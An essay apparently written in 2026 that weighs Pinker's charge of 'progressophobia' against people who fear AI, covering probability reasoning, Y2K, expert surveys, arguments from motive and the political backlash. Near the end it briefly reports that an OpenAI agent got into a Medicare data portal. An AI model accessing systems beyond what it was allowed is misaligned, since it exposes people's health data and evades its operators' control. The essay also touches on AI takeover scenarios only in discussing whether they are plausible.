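Someone who first thought the two levels of risk equally likely would have put the chance of catastrophe over a century at 36 per cent. After the eighty years without one, they should still put it at about 27 per cent for the next hundred years. They would need about 250 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower risk by ten to one.

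Even this overstates the evidence when the technology is new. The years before a technology existed aren't evidence about its risk, just as a man's accident-free childhood isn't evidence about his driving. If the dangerous technology has existed for only three of the eighty years, the absence of a catastrophe favours the lower risk by less than 1.03 to one. Two centuries of falling child mortality are almost no evidence about superintelligence, although they are excellent evidence about vaccines and sewers.

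Extinction poses a further difficulty because nobody would survive to record it. Émile P. Torres, who studies existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), raises this in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, published under the name Phil Torres. Anyone who looks back at history will find that humanity hasn't died out, whether the risk was high or low. Cirillo and Taleb similarly point out that a big nuclear war in 1960 would have prevented their discussion. Smaller disasters and near misses do leave witnesses, so their record is more informative.

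The writer Freddie deBoer has an argument that doesn't depend on past progress or false alarms. He reckons that humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so it would be a strange coincidence if ours were the most important century, and he thinks people naturally overrate their own time. In his reply, *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Scott Alexander also corrects deBoer's arithmetic (a century is 0.033 per cent of the total, not 0.33). The argument is a fair reason to start out sceptical. But the first nuclear weapons had to arrive in some century, and anyone who ruled them out in 1945 on these grounds would have been wrong.

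This removes a reason to feel reassured about AI, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. The case for alarm still has to rest on arguments about what an AI would do.

### Y2K and other false alarms

People have long predicted the end of the world, and so far none of these predictions has come true. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) jokes that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds supply, but accepts that each prediction needs evaluating on its own reasoning. Pinker's favourite example of a false alarm is the Y2K bug, and he calls the fear of annihilation by AI a 21st-century version of it.

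Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so their programs would read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that on 1 January 2000 bank balances would vanish and planes would crash. The world spent about a hundred billion dollars on repairs. Pinker, a former programmer, was in New Zealand, the first country to reach midnight, and nothing happened except that his laptop showed one date as "Jan. 1, 19100".

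The obvious reply is that nothing happened at Y2K because the repairs worked. Torres points out that the short New York Times article Pinker cites, and its accompanying video, are much more balanced than Pinker is. According to the video, a US Senate report found that government and industry had averted a crisis, while perhaps overspending by 30 per cent. The article adds that lessons from the work helped financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

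Pinker reasonably answers that many countries and small businesses made no preparations for Y2K and had no problems either. They are the nearest thing to a control group, and strong evidence against the wilder predictions. If unrepaired chips were going to stop lifts and melt down power stations, they should have done so somewhere. Their experience is weaker evidence about an American bank with forty-year-old accounting software, because the places that didn't prepare may have relied less on old computers or bought programs that somebody else had already fixed. Y2K probably put some accounts at risk but no planes.

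AI offers no comparison group of people who did not prepare, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill them too. More generally, a warning that works looks afterwards like a false alarm. Pinker himself lists the ozone hole among the problems the world has dealt with, and that happened because people listened to the scientists who raised the alarm.

Still, forecasters who keep getting it wrong should lose credit. In his reply to Taleb, Pinker noted that people had called nuclear terrorism highly probable by 1990, then by 2000, 2005 and 2010. A forecaster who can always answer "Just you wait!" can never be proved wrong. Pinker now makes a similar complaint about "AI 2027". "AI 2027" gave 2027 as the single most likely year, although its authors' median dates were later. But in the passage Pinker quotes, the AI kills everyone in mid-2030, so human survival through 2027 won't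 refute it. Slower AI progress than the story describes would count against it much sooner.

### What "one in three" means

Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker argues that since nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, the probability of such an event is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence".

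Pinker is right that Alexander's figure is not a measured likelihood. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the same point about every such estimate, often called a "p(doom)", and warns that television viewers will mistake it for one. But the same is true of all probabilities for one-off events, including elections, because the events can't be rerun to see how often each outcome occurs. Pinker himself uses such a probability when he remarks that Alexander's figure makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination, and links to a betting market for the comparison.

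The better objection is that nobody can check a forecaster's record on extinction. Bettors who overrate Rubio lose money, and over many elections we can see whose 30 per cent forecasts come true about 30 per cent of the time. Alexander can be tested only on nearer questions, such as how good the next model will be. He has done well on those, which is some reason to trust him about the pace of AI but much less reason to trust him about what an AI smarter than people would do. I'd read "one in five to one in three" as "I think this is quite likely to kill us, and I wouldn't be surprised to be wrong." That is imprecise but still meaningful, because somebody who believes it should act very differently from somebody who thinks the chance is one in a million. Somebody who calls extinction "very unlikely" is also reporting how confident they are.

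Pinker goes further and says that biases, and the respect commentators get for sounding grave, inflate these readouts. His footnote cites six pages of *Better Angels*, but Torres checked them and found no mention of availability or negativity bias. Torres also cites an informal survey of experts whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent. Pinker could fairly call that a collection of readouts from people who chose to study such risks.

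It is unclear whether availability bias makes people overestimate or underestimate the risk of extinction. People overrate the likelihood of events they can easily recall, and no one remembers a human extinction, but films have shown many imaginary ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise campaigners to use the bias by telling stories of present harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, because they think an AI takeover is too remote from experience to move people.

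### Whether warnings do harm

Pinker also argues that talk of doom is itself dangerous. A false alarm can be a catastrophe, as when fear of a mythical "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, or when the United States invaded Iraq over weapons Iraq didn't have. These examples show well that acting on a bad warning can do harm, but not that warnings are bad on average. To show that, Pinker would also have to count the warnings that people wrongly ignored, such as those about Nazi Germany in the 1930s. The missile gap does seem uncomfortably similar to the situation in AI, where fear of a rival's progress can also start a race.

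Pinker also thinks that because people can't worry about everything, exotic threats will make climate change and nuclear war seem less urgent. Critics of AI doom often similarly complain that talk of it distracts from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 Nature editorial that made this complaint. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions one version of it, in which talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. ChatGPT may instead have caused both the investment and the fear.

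*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments testing the complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from AI's present harms. The experiments involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall. The main sign of distraction was in the second experiment, where people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of significance after correction for multiple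 tests, and it didn't recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people forget about biased algorithms, at least within one survey. Pinker makes a different claim, about climate change and nuclear war. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also observes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulation. Even if voters can worry about both risks, a minister with little time for AI may well spend it on the wrong one.

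Pinker calls fatalism "the greatest danger of all", because people who think humanity is doomed have no reason to give anything up to save it. He introduces the idea with a New York Times line to the effect that any reasonable person who looked at the facts would decide that "humanity is screwed". Torres objects that the line comes from a review of a book about nuclear weapons, whose author meant that somebody would probably use one again. Torres also wrote to Eric Zencey, whom Pinker quotes on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking". Zencey replied that the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context", since he did believe that an ecological disaster was coming.

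Pinker replied that he had used both lines as apt sayings and had never claimed that the people he quoted agreed with him. This reasonably defends the Zencey quotation, because a person can find the apocalypse seductive and still expect one. It works less well for the newspaper line, which Pinker offers as an example of the fatalism he fears. He also suggested that his book threatened Torres's career, but that is a claim about Torres's motive and doesn't answer the criticism.

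The survey he cites is more important than the quotations. Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, questioned 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in early 2013. Pinker reports that most of those who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that the outlook is grim and that people should therefore concentrate on themselves and their loved ones. That is true, but he leaves out two comparisons:

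| | Chance of our way of life ending: 50% or more | Below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| We have to look after ourselves and those we love | 52% | 42% |
| We need to transform our worldview and way of life | 79% | 77% |

The pessimists were ten percentage points more likely to want to look after their own, and slightly more likely to want to change the world. Among people who saw at least an even chance of human extinction, 60 per cent wanted to look after their own, against 44 per cent of the rest, while support for changing the world was almost the same in both groups. This gives Pinker's worry some support, but most of these people hadn't given up. The survey also can't show whether pessimism makes people withdraw or whether withdrawn people are more pessimistic.

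*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) offers a theoretical case for Pinker's view. People who think everyone may soon be dead have less reason to invest in the future, and preventing extinction is such an investment. Acknowledging the risk could therefore make people less willing to pay to reduce it.

Belief in the apocalypse doesn't always make people fatalistic. About a third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime, according to *End of world beliefs are common*. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, an account of the same research, reports that people who think the end is near and that humans will cause it are more willing to support extreme action against global threats. People who believe God controls the end are less willing. In AI doom scenarios, humans cause the catastrophe, so on this evidence belief in AI doom should produce more activists than fatalists.

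The evidence on AI specifically is thin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk on the subject. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent, yet 96 per cent of those who answered afterwards still wanted the risk to be a global priority. The survey had no comparison group, and people who attend such a talk are hardly typical.

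Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy groups, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme for mobilising people in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. The researchers suggest that people push away reminders of death, which is closer to avoidance than to the despair Pinker describes. Pinker grants that people's emotions "are irrelevant if the risks are real". If so, a message that frightens people into looking away should be rewritten rather than withdrawn.

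## Whether the label fits people who fear AI, and how techno-optimists use it

Someone who fears AI is a progressophobe, in Pinker's sense, only if they also dislike the idea that human life has improved and can improve further. Whether a person accepts that life has improved is therefore a separate question from whether they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe.

Pinker accepts that the world has improved and doesn't fear an AI catastrophe. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, seems to hold a similar view. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he told Lehmann (2026) that the idea of machines rising up to wipe out humanity is "complete and absolute nonsense", and that AI will have "some incredibly positive impacts".

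Aaronson also accepts Pinker's account of improvement ("I agree with his facts, and with his interpretations of the facts"), but he looks at the same world and is "terrified rather than hopeful". He imagines a book published in 1923 about how much life had improved for Europe's Jews since their emancipation. Even if all its facts had been right, its forecast would have been horribly wrong. In 2018 he was only mildly afraid of AI, because other dangers seemed more urgent, but in 2022 he went to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

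Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is a clearer example of someone who hopes for progress and fears AI. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he hoped that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) documents that he was also discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The forecast "AI 2027" combines the same hope and fear in a story where AI cures most diseases before it kills everyone. According to *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), the forecasters also have a plan in which nobody builds superintelligence, but they prefer one that builds it slowly and carefully by 2040. This preference suggests that they don't hate progress, since people who did would surely choose the first plan.

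The label does fit Ted Kaczynski, the former mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs, because he hated progress even though he knew of its benefits. In his 1995 manifesto, he called the Industrial Revolution and its consequences "a disaster for the human race", while granting that industry had greatly lengthened lives in advanced countries. He also warned that people might drift into such dependence on machines that they would have to accept all the machines' decisions.

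People who reject both progress and AI doom are harder to find. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, fiercely criticises AI but calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid its known harms. She objects to data centres, AI weapons and the billionaires who profit from them. She could hold all these views and still accept that child mortality has fallen, so calling her a progressophobe on this evidence would be a mistake. But her example does show that people can be hostile to the AI industry without fearing extinction.

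### What AI researchers expect

Fear of AI is common among the people who build it, which would be surprising if the fear came mainly from dislike of technology. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 survey, led by Katja Grace, of people who had published at leading AI venues. Alexander reports that over half of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness. He adds that 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

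That wording includes futures in which everyone survives but humans have permanently lost control, so a 10 per cent answer doesn't mean a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. The questions hardly change from one survey to the next. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that each researcher in the 2023 survey got one of three versions: one about "future AI advances" in general, one about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and one about the next 100 years. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the version. Alexander doesn't say which version his 2024 figure comes from, so it is hard to tell how much opinion has shifted.

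Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that merely asking researchers for a probability of extinction encourages them to take the idea seriously. Worried researchers might also be more likely to respond, and only 15 per cent of those invited in 2023 did. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation didn't mention risk. She also found that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else.

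That result makes it hard to explain the fear by status, because people don't build reputations on a subject they can barely remember thinking about. It is also a reason not to treat the figure as expert knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly found that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. But the surveys do show that many people whose job is to advance technology are worried about where it leads. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

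### Whether a motive is evidence

Pinker's defenders could drop the claim that people who fear AI deny progress, and say instead that the same weaknesses cause both pessimism about progress and fear of AI. Technologists have seen the same killer-robot films as everyone else. A researcher who warns of the end of the world sounds important, and a community devoted to preventing it will attract people who were already afraid. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, writes that most people who call AI dangerous "need it to be dangerous, because being dangerous makes them important." Wennerberg believes that safety researchers are sincere, but suspects they secretly enjoy the thought of fighting a machine army. Aaronson calls himself "a worrywart by temperament".

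Even if all of this is true, AI could still be dangerous, just as a hypochondriac can still be ill. Rejecting a belief just because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Wennerberg avoids it by declining to judge whether the predictions are right.

The cause of a belief can still be a reason to trust it less, if that cause would have produced the belief whether or not the danger was real. A smoke alarm that goes off at six every evening, fire or no fire, isn't evidence of a fire tonight, but it isn't evidence against one either.

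For example, suppose that 60 per cent of safety researchers would be alarmed if the danger were real, and 20 per cent would be alarmed even if it weren't. Then learning that a randomly chosen researcher is alarmed should triple your odds that the danger is real. But if temperament and prestige would alarm 60 per cent of them in either case, learning that one is alarmed should not change your odds.

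Even a full explanation of the fear would only be a reason to discount frightened people's testimony. It wouldn't refute their arguments, because anyone can check whether training might give a model the wrong goals without knowing who first worried about it. It would cast more doubt on their probability estimates. When Alexander estimates the chance of extinction, he is asking readers to trust his judgment as well as his arguments, and a bias could easily raise his estimate.

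Messer offers some evidence that the gloom came before the reasons. He says doomers spent a decade predicting mass unemployment, then switched to extinction in late 2023, when the jobs hadn't disappeared. His figures on jobs are a fair answer to anyone who expected a collapse by now, since American unemployment was still only about 4.5 per cent in August 2026. But his history is wrong, because Amodei was discussing extinction in 2013 and Pinker was rebutting stories of AI takeover in 2015.

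Others suspect that AI companies talk about doom to advertise their products or to get rules that keep out competitors. Alexander replies that academics with no company to promote are just as worried, and that several people have given up a lot of money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. This is good evidence against greed as a motive, but weaker evidence against a wish to matter, since people often give up money for that.

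Optimists have motives too, so we can also ask whether they would call AI safe even if it weren't. Messer, who complains that the storytellers have "something to sell", is a co-founder of Collective[i], which sells AI to businesses. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. LeCun is the only one of the three who isn't worried, and he runs a $3 billion AI company. Someone who has spent years looking forward to AI's cures also has a reason to hope that the danger is imaginary. LeCun may still be right, but anyone who discounts Hinton's alarm because of prestige also has reason to discount LeCun's view because of his company.

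### The quarrel over personal attacks

Arguments about motives also make people angry. When Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate in September 2026, he accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people who fear AI do so only because they are male, are untrustworthy because of their "unconventional lifestyles", and are paranoid. This puzzled Pinker, who replied that he had never called Alexander names or even publicly disagreed with him, and that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person."

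Pinker is entitled to call a scenario preposterous, and Alexander shouldn't take that as an insult. But some of Pinker's arguments are about the people who fear AI. Alexander's complaint about being male, for example, looks like an unfriendly summary of Pinker's 2015 remark about "alpha-male psychology". Attributing a belief to its holders' psychology is a claim about them, however politely it is made. Pinker would have been fairer to show that the belief is false before explaining why people hold it.

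### The argument without the word

The comedian Bill Maher used the word "progressophobia" on his HBO programme *Real Time* in June 2021. He credited Pinker with the term and described it as a brain disorder that stops liberals from recognising progress. He was talking about social questions such as race, not AI. He also made the complaint more partisan than Pinker's by directing it at liberals instead of intellectuals.

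The word "progressophobia" seems to be rare in arguments about AI, where the usual insult is "doomer", but the argument behind it is much more common. Its best-known version is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. Andreessen wrote that society had suffered six decades of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, under names that included "existential risk", "sustainability" and "trust and safety". The word "campaign" implies that people spread pessimism deliberately, whereas Pinker blames it mostly on biases that nobody chose.

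Andreessen also argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that letting people die for lack of an AI that someone had prevented was "a form of murder". Delaying a cure does kill people, but haste could kill people too. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is an absurdly generous assumption, and a pause delayed it by a year. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. Whether a pause would do that is debatable, and Andreessen's argument doesn't settle the question because it leaves out extinction.

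By 2025 American officials were using similar language. In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Despite the optimism in the title, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded by accusing the company of fear-mongering to capture its regulators.

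### The backlash of September 2026

The language became harsher after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of racing towards superintelligence, Chivers (2026) reported the next day in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. Amodei then wrote that the industry must slow down, and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

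The backlash came almost at once. Donald Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has funded much AI-safety work. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorts more than 10,000 tweets from the period into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine spiked just after Coxon's resignation.

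Johnston found that much of the material came from accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, including Andreessen Horowitz and Leading The Future. But he also found active critics with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left who dismiss the fears as hype.

This is good evidence that people with an interest in weak regulation promoted the backlash, and weaker evidence that they coordinated it. An unplanned reaction to a viral post would also produce a sudden spike. Johnston used keywords to search for these particular attacks, so his collection can't show what share of all the criticism came from the industry. He is also a party to the dispute, since he founded the Midas Project, which campaigns against what it sees as reckless behaviour by AI companies. He concedes that AI-safety groups are well funded too and deserve scepticism.

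Some of the criticism that month was about security rather than progress or politics. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) called doomers "the risk". He argued that they care so much about giving a superintelligence the right goals that they neglect ordinary security. His example was an OpenAI agent that got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, on 18 June. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, in an email to Medicare's public inbox. Someone who fears extinction could fully agree with Korman's complaint about that email.

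Pinker agrees with the techno-optimists that most doom scenarios are preposterous, but he disagrees with them about much else. He wants governments to regulate AI, and his letter to Alexander appeared under the line "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive." In *Enlightenment Now* he also called for carbon pricing and international cooperation on climate change, while Andreessen counts "sustainability" among the slogans of the enemy. They also disagree about Nietzsche, whom Pinker's chapter on progressophobia counts among the prophets of doom and Andreessen's manifesto lists as a patron saint.
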